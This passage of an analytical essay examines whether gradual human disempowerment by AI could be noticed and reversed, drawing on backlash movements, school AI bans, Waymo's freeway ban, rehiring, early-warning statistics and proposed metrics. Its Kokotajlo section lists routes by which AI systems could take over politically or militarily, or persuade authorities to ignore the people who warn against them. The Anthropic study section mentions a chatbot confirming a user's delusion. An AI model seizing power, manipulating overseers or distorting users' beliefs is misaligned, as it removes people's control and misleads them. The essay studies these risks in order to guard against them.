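### Conflict and backlash

People might well demand a change of course. Jedlička objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and blames this on the social theory behind them. Both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat society as a set of interacting systems, an approach that sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict. In their scenarios, society therefore slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent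 it. That assumption may be reasonable late in the process, but early on, most police officers would still be human.

Jedlička describes several ways resistance could form. People tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Those who lose their jobs to AI may organise, and many will be skilled professionals, who may be better at it than the manual workers of the nineteenth century. Countries with different laws and institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so some may still have human experts who could train others.

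Resistance could even begin before the losses. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

Backlash can delay a change without restoring anyone's influence. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He notes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. British workers did become much more powerful later in the century, through trade unions and the vote, but the economy still needed millions of people to run its growing number of machines.

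Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won contract rules on how studios may use AI. They could do this because the studios still needed people to write scripts.

Grievances are likely to grow as AI replaces more people, while the leverage of those people shrinks. As a crude illustration, let *a* be the share of work that AI does. Suppose the number of people with a grievance is proportional to *a* and the leverage of each to the work that people still do, 1 − *a*. The pressure they can exert is then proportional to

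a(1 − a)

In this example, resistance is greatest when AI does half the work. At 90% it is no greater than at 10%, although people would have nine times as much work to take back. Real movements are far less regular, but the example shows how resistance could rise for years, looking like healthy correction, and then fade.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a powerful bloc to defend it. A failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or even fix a society's path permanently. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that turned out well.

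### Restrictions in schools

Some corrections have already happened. On 2 September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). New York's ban also lasts one year. It covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students, with exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*).

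In New York, at least, organised pressure clearly mattered. In March the city had proposed a much looser policy that left most decisions to individual teachers. Parents, teachers and students campaigned against it, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". In Los Angeles, *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised even the school board. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) notes that the district had launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, only two and a half years earlier, and that the platform later failed.

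The Los Angeles and New York school districts had banned ChatGPT once before, in December 2022 and January 2023 respectively. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo expects the districts to face organised opposition if they retreat again, which they did not face the first time.

Removing AI from New York City's schools already takes more work than it did in 2023, when the city only had to block a website. For the new ban, the city said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs its schools already used, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using, and it was unclear how they would enforce the ban. Still, the teachers had all taught without AI a few years earlier, and most presumably remember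 how.

### Driverless cars on freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, taking back a function the company wanted to keep. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state issued the order after three of the cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California.

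The department could act quickly because Waymo needed its permit, human drivers could easily replace the service, and passengers lost little more than time. Fortune reported in November that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The case shows that regulators will sometimes restrict an AI system that is safer than people on average if its mistakes are visible and strange enough.

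But California restricted Waymo's cars without deciding that people should do the driving. The cars kept running on city streets, and the freeway ban lasts only until the company fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second halt of the year, so the cars had already come back once. If each halt leads to better software and a return to the road, they will make delegation safer and more lasting.

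### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have rehired people after automating their work. According to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality checks and let go of veteran engineers who used to do them. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers because the AI tools had not performed as expected. That month, it ranked first among mainstream brands in a well-known survey of new-car quality for the first time in sixteen years. Ford still uses the AI and credits it with part of the improvement.

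Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Bussewitz (2026) describes this case in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* and notes that nobody really knows how common such reversals are.

The most quoted figure for rehiring after AI replacement is hard to believe. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed 1,029 employed Americans, and nearly one in five said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. That share of all employed Americans would be around 30 million people, which doesn't fit the Census Bureau's survey, where nearly all firms reported no effect of AI on their total employment. The headline of *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026)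 instead gives the figure as a share of workers whom AI had replaced, which would be far fewer people.

Workers may also regain work without regaining bargaining power. In SHL's survey, 51% of returning workers said they would want a substantial pay rise. But *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. If a company replaces customer service workers in Stockholm with software and then hires people in a cheaper country, humans are doing the work again, but they have little influence over the company.

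### Public opinion

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. This fits Jedlička's view that societies won't stay passive.

Opinion can only change things through institutions, however. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's societies are as well aligned with their people as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. If they aren't, people have less influence to lose but also weaker means of defending it. Polls on the pace of AI also don't measure what people would give up to slow it, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still use a chatbot.

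### What early reversals can tell us

The reversals so far show that people do not simply accept whatever AI brings, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could still go back after twenty years of dependence. Suppose one theory is that societies will correct course at every stage, and another is that they will do so easily at first and then get stuck. If reversals in 2026 were 95% likely under the first theory and 90% likely under the second, and both theories seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the reversals would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to only about 51%.

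All of these reversals were also fairly easy. The old skills still existed, someone had clear authority to act, and no rival country gained a decisive advantage. In most of them, the AI had visibly performed badly. Ford wanted its engineers back because the cars weren't good enough. Companies will have this reason less often as AI improves, and gradual disempowerment is mostly a worry about AI that works well. The school restrictions are more informative in this respect, because many parents objected to what AI might do to children even when it worked.

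The sceptics would have much better evidence if people gave up more to keep or regain control. For example, a government might bring back human tax assessors even though the software makes fewer mistakes, or a company's board might turn down a profitable plan because its AI adviser warned that the directors would lose control. The evidence would be stronger still if the decision lasted through a recession or a change of government.

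Evidence that societies would not correct course in time would include restrictions that lapse once attention moves on, exceptions that grow until they cover most uses, and large majorities in polls that produce no laws for years. The Los Angeles and New York school districts will provide a small test in 2027, when their one-year restrictions run out. Both gave up their first bans within months, before AI was part of much of their software. If the districts keep the new restrictions even though their suppliers have built AI into most of their products, that would be modest evidence that people can still reverse a change after it has begun to become established.

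## Whether the threshold could be seen in advance

A society can correct course in time only if enough people notice that time is running out. Ecologists and climate scientists try to anticipate sudden shifts, such as a lake turning murky or an ocean current collapsing, by looking for early-warning signals. These are statistical changes, like slower recovery from shocks, that can precede a shift. If dependence on AI has a tipping point like the one in Battu's model, the same signals might appear before people reach it.

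### Slower recovery from shocks

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explained in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that the forces returning a system to normal weaken as it approaches many kinds of tipping point. A canoe loaded with more and more cargo takes longer to right itself after each wave, well before it turns over.

Suppose a disturbance fades at a rate λ, so that a fraction exp(−λt) of it remains after time t. If random shocks of strength σ keep hitting the system, and someone measures it at intervals of Δt, then

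autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next. Both quantities rise as λ falls, because the effects of old shocks are still present when new ones arrive.

A country could test its tax assessors every year on their work without AI. If λ is 1 per year and a wave of retirements lowers the average score, 37% of the drop remains a year later. If λ falls to 0.2, 82% remains. The year-to-year autocorrelation of the scores then rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and their variance increases fivefold, even if the average score hardly moves.

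Detecting this change would take decades. An autocorrelation of a, estimated from n measurements, has a standard error of roughly √((1 − a²)/n). With ten yearly scores from before the change and ten from after it, the rise of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.35, so chance could easily produce it. For the rise to reach twice its standard error, the country would need about 24 years of scores from each period, 48 in all, and would still miss a real change about half the time. Testing every day would only cut the 48 years to about 30, because scores taken a day apart are nearly the same.

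The assessors might not have that long. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), λ² falls in a straight line as conditions steadily worsen toward the best-known type of tipping point. When λ has dropped from 1 to 0.2, λ² has dropped from 1 to 0.04, so the system has covered 96% of the distance to the tipping point. If that took 24 years, the tipping point is one year away. This estimate is rough because the straight line is reliable only close to the tipping point, but it suggests that the warning could easily come too late.

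The waiting time depends on how quickly the system normally recovers. If the assessors usually recovered from a loss in a month instead of a year, 48 months of monthly tests would be as informative as 48 years of yearly ones.

### How well the signals have worked

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how well rising variance separates systems approaching a tipping point from stable ones. They fitted a stable and a deteriorating model to each of three sets of data and generated 500 simulated records from each model. They then set a variance alarm to go off for 5% of the stable records.

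| Data | Measurements | Caught by rising variance | Caught by a fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was almost useless for the water fleas and the ice core, because an alarm that went off at random would also catch 5% of the deteriorating systems. An alarm sensitive enough to catch 90% of them gave false alarms for 49% to 93% of the stable systems. The fitted model did much better because it tested for one specific pattern, a steady approach to a known type of tipping point. Nobody knows whether dependence on AI follows that pattern.

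If 10 out of 100 professions were approaching a threshold, an alarm that performed as rising variance did on the simulated population would go off for two or three of those ten and for four or five of the other ninety. Only about a third of the alarms would be correct, and most of the professions in danger would get no warning. The value of such an alarm depends on what people do when it goes off. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a precaution that costs nothing is worth taking without any warning. A country might therefore keep a few trainees in every profession, and use the alarm only for decisions such as rehiring thousands of people.

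Warning signals found in hindsight can be misleading. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, also from 2012, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population whose conditions never changed. In 266 runs it died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before these extinctions, although no tipping point was approaching. A population that dies out by chance has to go through a run of declines first, and this looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studies only past collapses will therefore find warning signals before many of them, including some that nobody could have predicted.

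Tests on real ecosystems have had mixed results. In a whole-lake experiment, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Shallow lakes are the best case for the method, according to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that even for lakes, the signals have "limited applicability" to real monitoring data. A larger test by Burthe and colleagues, summarised in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), covered 170 results for variance, of which 9% were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes. For autocorrelation, 13% were correct.

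The review of ecological studies also describes "flickering", in which a lake switches back and forth between two stable states, clear and murky, for years before it stays murky. The repeated bans on AI in New York's schools could be an early form of flickering, but they could also show a society correcting its course, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) explains why a real signal can still be useless. In its models, honeybee colonies had the right kind of tipping point for such a signal. But in simulated measurements, a one-year record showed no lasting signal at any sampling rate, and in a 27-year record the signals took about 1,600 days to become detectable, far too long to be of use to a beekeeper.

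The final test used ten real hives, five of which had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed. Each signal received a score for how well it separated the collapsing hives from the healthy ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In daily data, rising variance scored 0.32, rising autocorrelation 0.48, and a fall in average temperature 0.57. The fall in average temperature scored 0.66 in data taken every twenty minutes. Ten hives are too few to rank the signals with confidence, but the result favours simple measures. A ministry that wants to know whether its staff are losing a skill should probably look at their average score before looking at how the scores fluctuate.

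### Shocks and fast change

A big enough wave can capsize even an empty canoe. The canoe rights itself quickly until that wave hits, so nobody could predict the accident from how it moves. In their follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings accept that purely random shifts may never be detectable in advance. For dependence on AI, the wave might be a war that leads a government to automate its army, or a financial crisis in which firms dismiss their remaining experts within a few months.

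Speed alone can also cause a collapse. Suppose a profession could adapt to any level of AI use over thirty years, because it would have time to retrain its teachers and redesign its courses. If the same change happens in three years, the teachers leave before the new courses exist, and the profession collapses. The collapse happens without AI use passing any critical level, and without the profession's recovery from setbacks slowing down beforehand. The risk matters because AI use has been spreading quickly.

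One system can also cause another to tip. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system tips, the warning time for the faster one shrinks to roughly the time the slow system takes to tip. AI might change an economy over twenty years, but if a country's main employers then automate within two years, there may be only two years' warning before its tax system and trade unions tip too.

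Du Plessis and colleagues describe safe overshoots, in which a system crosses its threshold but returns because conditions improve before it has time to collapse. A country that used more AI than its professions could withstand might still keep most of its skills if it cut back within a year or two. So even a late warning can help a government that can act quickly.

### Whether anyone has tried this with AI

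*The enrichment paradox* suggests monitoring AI-dependent skills for slower recovery and rising variance, but nobody appears to have looked for these signals in data on AI dependence.

In that paper's model, people's skill would be a poor warning sign of the threshold. When people are near full capability, they recover lost skill at a rate of about 0.05 per time unit, however good the AI is. But as the AI improves, they return to their own work more slowly after a temporary burst of delegation. With the paper's baseline values, the rate of return falls from 0.25 when the AI's capability is 0.5 to 0.075 when it is 0.85, the level of the simulated threshold. Recording how quickly people stop using an AI tool after a busy period would therefore be more informative than recording their test scores. The paper also attributes its threshold largely to random fluctuations, and tipping caused by such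 fluctuations often gives little warning.

A more basic obstacle is that the method needs long series of measurements of what people can do without AI, and hardly any employer collects them. Scheffer and colleagues mention a quicker way, disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery. A drill in which staff work for a day without AI could serve as the disturbance.

### Why prosperity is a poor guide

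Some of the hives in the bee study stayed warm for weeks while losing bees. Economic output could similarly stay high or even rise while people lose influence, which could mislead them.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the point of no return could come years before economic growth accelerates. Better AI would cause both, but through different abilities and after different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect them at the same time. AI has to become cheaper than millions of workers to speed up a whole economy, and companies have to build new products and factories. But a single AI system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

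Kokotajlo lists eight ways this could happen and leaves room for others that nobody has thought of:

- AI advances so suddenly that it can do everything before the economy has had time to respond.
- AI systems take over politically or militarily.
- AI systems win without a takeover, by persuading the authorities to ignore the few people who warn against them.
- A company or government that dismisses the risks uses AI to win the argument.
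- Rival powers keep their best AI secret, so it adds little to the economy.
- AI persuasion damages public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problem.
- Causing a catastrophe turns out to be easier than raising growth.
- AI research tools improve so fast that dangerous systems exist before the older, useful ones have spread.

Kokotajlo's parallel with European expansion also fits this argument. World output did not start growing much faster until around 1850, long after Europeans had come to dominate the world's oceans.

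One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so one might expect growth to come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth would accelerate only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, which he guesses is 30%, and that by then AI could probably also do enough to cause a point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies can put new AI products into use within months. Another possible objection is that GDP is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague measure of the right thing, but agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better sign than GDP. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added in support of Kokotajlo that major new technologies can lower output at first, while firms pay to adapt.

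The essay dates from December 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In later surveys, most executives saw no effect of AI on productivity. This is consistent with the delay the essay predicted, but it would also be consistent with AI not being very important.

Most of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve someone or something seizing power. His argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because AI that did most people's work should raise output, so growth would probably accelerate before disempowerment was complete. But people would see the growth as good news. Suppose an economy grows by 6% a year for twenty years while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Output more than triples, and total wages still rise by 7%. Politicians could truthfully say that total wages had never been higher, even though the economy would depend on workers only a third as much as before.

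### When the observers are losing capacity too

In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken them further. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city frightens witnesses and bribes police officers. The official crime figures also look better when people are too scared to report crimes.

To respond to a threat, people have to understand it, agree on what to do and be able to do it. Most discussion of reversibility concerns the ability to act. Losing the ability to understand the threat may be worse, because people then don't know that they should worry about the other two.

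Suppose an audit office finds 80% of the mistakes in a government's accounts. In a year with 1,000 mistakes, it reports 800. The office then delegates most of its checking to an AI system that misses the same kinds of mistakes as the software that prepares the accounts, and the office now finds only 40% of mistakes. If the number of mistakes rises to 1,500, the office reports 600. Reported mistakes have fallen by 25% while actual mistakes have risen by 50%.

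An ability can also look intact until someone needs it. The airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had weaknesses that showed only in the simulator. A government may believe it could run its electricity grid by hand because the law provides for it, the manual exists and nobody has had to try. If it first tries during an emergency, it may discover that it passed the point of no return years earlier.

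People might not feel that they were losing anything. Someone who types one sentence and receives a finished research report can do more than before, and may feel more powerful. The AI system has made nearly all the choices in the report, but the user notices only those that turn out badly.

One could argue that institutions respond once they suffer real harm, but this is easier when the harm is obvious. The United States tightened airport security within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were unmistakably a disaster, after years of paying it little attention. In a disempowerment spiral, the harm is spread over many years, and the people whose job is to measure it may be among those affected.

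### Agreeing that there is a threat

Even people who see the same events may disagree about whether they add up to a danger, as has happened repeatedly in countries whose elected governments dismantled democracy step by step. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count 25 such countries since 1990. Only four have returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years. Somer and McCoy use strict criteria, and they note that some other studies are less pessimistic.

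They blame part of the problem on "regime uncertainty", in which citizens cannot tell whether a government is making policies they dislike or destroying the system that would let them vote it out. Some people are alarmed early and want drastic action, while others want more evidence first. A third group shares the alarm but sticks to ordinary politics because it expects drastic action to put the public off.

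In 2010 Türkiye's government held a referendum on a single package of 26 constitutional amendments. Most of them strengthened civil liberties and social rights, but a few made it easier for the government to fill the courts with its supporters. Many voters who cared about democracy judged the amendments one at a time, decided that the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Everything they needed to know was public, and better statistics would not have settled the argument, because the argument was about what the amendments would lead to.

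People may find it even easier to judge decisions to delegate work to AI one at a time, because each decision will usually have a good reason and there will often be no leader whose intentions they could question.

Raising the alarm early can also do harm. Opponents of Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez tried and failed to remove him in 2002 and 2003 with a coup, a general strike and mass protests. The opposition then spent much of the next decade divided and trying to regain its democratic credibility. It united in 2015 and won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, but by then the ruling party controlled the Supreme Court, which stripped the legislature of most of its power. Somer and McCoy also warn that people who hear that democracy has already gone may stop voting. Telling people that they have passed the point of no return with AI could discourage them in the same way.

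### Which thresholds people could see coming

Some thresholds, such as the third AI seat on the five-seat board, the signing of a treaty that no party can leave on its own, or the retirement of a profession's last teachers, follow from rules or simple arithmetic. Anyone who reads the rules and counts the staff could see these thresholds years in advance.

Statistical signals would be most useful for skills that recover within weeks or months and that many similar offices practise. Fifty tax offices could produce in a few years the measurements that would take one office half a century. But this works only if the offices have their bad years at different times. If they all rely on the same AI model, they may all have trouble at once, and an analyst would learn little more from fifty offices than from one.

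Bargaining power is harder to measure in advance, even with a formula for the threshold. In the earlier example of police holding a capital city, a refusal to obey orders stops working at 22% automation if 10% of the officers stay loyal to the ruler, and at 7% automation if 25% stay loyal. Nobody knows how many officers will stay loyal until a ruler gives the order, and the officers themselves may not know what they would do.

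A loss of human power that begins with a war or a sudden rush to automate could be complete before anyone had collected enough data to detect it. There are also no earlier cases to learn from for human society as a whole. Scheffer and colleagues see the same difficulty in predicting the climate. People would probably recognise society's point of no return only after several attempts to go back had failed.

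## Proposed indicators of reversibility

Researchers have proposed indicators that governments and companies could track, because waiting for several attempts at reversal to fail would be a harmful way to learn that people cannot go back. Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI or how much influence they have lost, and few measure how hard the change would be to undo.

The difference between AI use, human influence and reversibility matters because a society can score well on one and badly on another. Suppose a city lets AI time all its traffic lights, but the council still decides whether buses get priority, and an engineer could put the lights back on fixed timers in an afternoon. Meanwhile, the trustees of a pension fund consult AI only once, about who should manage the fund's savings, and sign the twenty-year contract it recommends without understanding the alternatives.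 The trustees have hardly used AI, but they have lost influence over the money and can't easily get it back.

### Metrics for the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for each of the systems they worry about:

- **Economy:** labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category distinct from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.
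- **State:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces; and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.
- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content that people mainly created, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become.

Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income. It is a reasonable measure of workers' leverage, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. AI's share would be more specific but much harder to calculate. If a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI and sells it for £2,000, it isn't clear how much of that to credit to the AI. The complexity of legislation is also an ambiguous indicator, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI could write them.

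All of these metrics track use or influence. Labour's share might fall to 40% in two countries, even though one still trains enough engineers and judges to manage without AI and the other stopped training them ten years ago.

Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring reversibility. They recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", meaning their ability to restore human decision-making if they had to. This would require keeping people with the right expertise, institutional knowledge, and working arrangements for deliberating and deciding together. They don't specify how to score this capacity. They also propose minimum levels of human participation, which would depend partly on how reversible a decision needs to be. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux said the team was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.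 The audits were still unfinished in June 2026.

### How often people overrule AI

Boudreaux also suggested watching some simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks a single AI system handles. Sahoo proposed counting how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations, and treated a falling rate as a sign that they are losing the ability to do so.

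The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose two benefits offices each override 2% of recommendations. In one office, the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the staff catch every mistake. In the other, it is wrong in 10% of cases and the staff catch only a fifth of them. The rate should also fall as the AI improves, even if the staff remain just as careful.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, suggests telling the two offices apart by sending the overseers some cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. If each office planted 50 errors, the first might catch nearly all and the second about ten. One reader replied that such tests would mostly contain the kinds of error people already expect. They would also miss cases in which the staff spot a problem but the organisation responds slowly, or not at all because it fears liability.

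Sahoo proposes four other proxies for lost capacity. One is the time people take to reach a decision divided by the time AI takes to make a recommendation. This ratio could be very misleading. If officials always take ten days and the AI's time falls from an hour to a minute, the ratio rises from 240 to 14,400, although the officials are as capable as before. Another proxy, how long policy experts stay in jobs concerned with preventing problems, is more informative about skills, though experts also leave for better pay. The other two are policy outcomes drifting away from anything voters had endorsed and a decline in institutions' ability to coordinate without AI. Of the five proxies, coordination without AI is the most relevant to reversal, because institutions would have to manage it after giving the AI up, but it is hard to observe while the AI is running. Sahoo has not yet tested any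 of the proxies on data.

A formal right to challenge AI could make matters worse. Sahoo describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a public register of objections and uses the appearance of accountability to justify delegating more to AI. The reviewers may be AI systems too, and it may be that almost no objections succeed. Anyone who counts challenges should therefore also count how many changed a decision.

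### Indexes of power and culture

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relation between two actors, A and B. It describes A's power over B using six factors: A's resources, the means A has of using them, which of B's actions A can affect, how much A can change the likelihood of each action, the costs to A, and the costs to B. For example, a technology company with money and computing power can offer a university free access to its models, and so make the university's researchers more likely to study what interests the company.

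The index would cover four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Experts from each group would settle the details through repeated rounds of questions. The index has no readings yet, but Kim and colleagues judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups.

Because all four groups consist of people, the index can't show people in general losing power to AI. If a company's directors stopped understanding their own AI systems while the company's influence over governments grew, the index would record a gain for the technology sector. Its most useful part for judging reversibility is the cost to B, which the paper describes in one place as the cost of complying with A and in another as the cost of refusing. A government would need to know something close to the cost of refusing before it dropped an AI supplier.

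Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Production:** 1 minus AI's share of the attention people give to cultural works.
- **Selection:** the share of decisions about what to show audiences that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight on channels that reach more people.
- **Participation:** the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by the time they spend interacting with people and AI together.
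- **Diversity:** the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1.

With invented scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 and equal weights, the index would be 0.75. Citizens' assemblies would set the real weights. Production and participation mainly measure use, while selection comes closer to measuring influence.

If any score fell by more than a set number of percentage points within twelve months, regulators would have to review the AI systems involved. This rule could miss the gradual change it is meant to catch. With a limit of 5 points, the production score could fall by 4 points every year for ten years, from 80% to 40%, without triggering a review. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would solve this. Sahoo acknowledges a similar problem with the diversity score, which could rise if human-made culture became more uniform, even though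 AI-made culture was no more varied than before.

### Putting a price on going back

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a protocol to help an organisation decide whether to automate a particular role. The protocol scores reversibility directly. Automation must first have an expected net benefit of at least 15%. The role then gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four risks: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, loss of public trust, and exposure to regulation. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation, as does a weighted average of 0.60 or more. In the paper's stylised examples, a company can automate invoice entry but should keep people in charge of responding to system failures.

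The cost of going back is part of the score for regulatory exposure, because a future law might require the organisation to bring people back:

reversal = estimated cost of reintroducing human oversight / €500,000, up to a maximum of 1

regulatory exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal

One of the paper's examples is a role that approves loans in the UK. It involves credit decisions and sensitive data, so its score for consequences is 1. Three bodies audit it, the law requires human review, and regulators have punished similar failures before, so its jurisdiction score is 0.913. Restoring human oversight would cost €200,000, which gives a reversal score of 0.4. The total is

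0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.85

This score is above 0.70, so the AI may process loans only under human supervision. The cost of reversal does not affect that result, because the score would be above 0.70 whether reversal were free (0.77) or cost €50 million (0.97).

The national tax office that delegated its assessments over ten years would get the opposite result. Suppose it is in an EU country and three bodies audit it, but no law requires human review and regulators have not punished similar failures. It handles sensitive data and its decisions affect taxpayers directly, but it makes no credit decisions. Even with the maximum reversal score, its regulatory exposure is only 0.52. The difficulty of reversing the automation would therefore not stop it, though other risks might.

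One reason is reversal's low weight. It can add at most 0.2 to regulatory exposure, so it can change the outcome only when the other two terms total between 0.5 and 0.7. Regulatory exposure counts for 30% of the final weighted average, so reversal can add at most 0.06 to that average.

The €500,000 cap is also a problem. That amount would pay ten tax assessors for a year at €50,000 each, and the office once had 4,000. As the staff left, the cost of going back could rise from €500,000 to €500 million while the score stayed at 1. A cap like this may suit a small team in a bank, but the score then leaves out the growth in cost that makes a reversible decision irreversible.

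A second term, called recovery, contributes 35% of the resilience score:

recovery = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − h/48)

Here b is 0.3 if a manual backup exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, and h is the number of hours the organisation can tolerate without the service, up to 48. Higher scores mean more risk. The loan role has no backup, and the organisation can tolerate 24 hours without it, so its recovery score is 0.60, or 0.64 after the paper rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Together with the other terms, this gives a resilience score of 0.61. A manual backup would lower the resilience score to 0.51.

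The recovery term suits an outage better than a permanent return to human work, because it depends on how long the organisation can wait, not on how long people would need to take over. A backup also counts in full even if nobody has used it for years. Another part of the resilience score seems backwards. It gives a role a lower risk score if the role currently detects new kinds of threat, although automating that role could remove the people who detect them.

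The score for unwritten knowledge includes a term for irreversibility, based on the experience and training a role requires. This term comes closest to testing whether people could relearn the work, but it caps training at 24 months, so a profession that takes eight years to learn gets the same training score as one that takes two.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose a measure for whole processes called automation debt, which is the share of working time in the process that the organisation has automated. A warning appears at 80%, unless the law requires a human at some step. In a loan process with five equal steps, a legally required human check on one step cancels the warning, even though the staff who do that check might be unable to perform the other four steps or might approve whatever the AI recommends.

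The paper acknowledges that its weights come from a consensus within the lab, that nobody has yet measured whether two people would fill in the forms the same way, and that a comparison with the results of past decisions is still under way. The protocol's main advantage is that someone has to estimate the money and time needed to go back before the staff leave. That estimate would be more informative if reported on its own, in euros and months, than as a small part of a combined score.

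### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* is the only large study with actual measurements. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where some of the authors work. One AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

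The study counts people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm, from none to severe. The potential was severe for beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for values if the user systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

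Anthropic reported these rates of severe cases:

| Category | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
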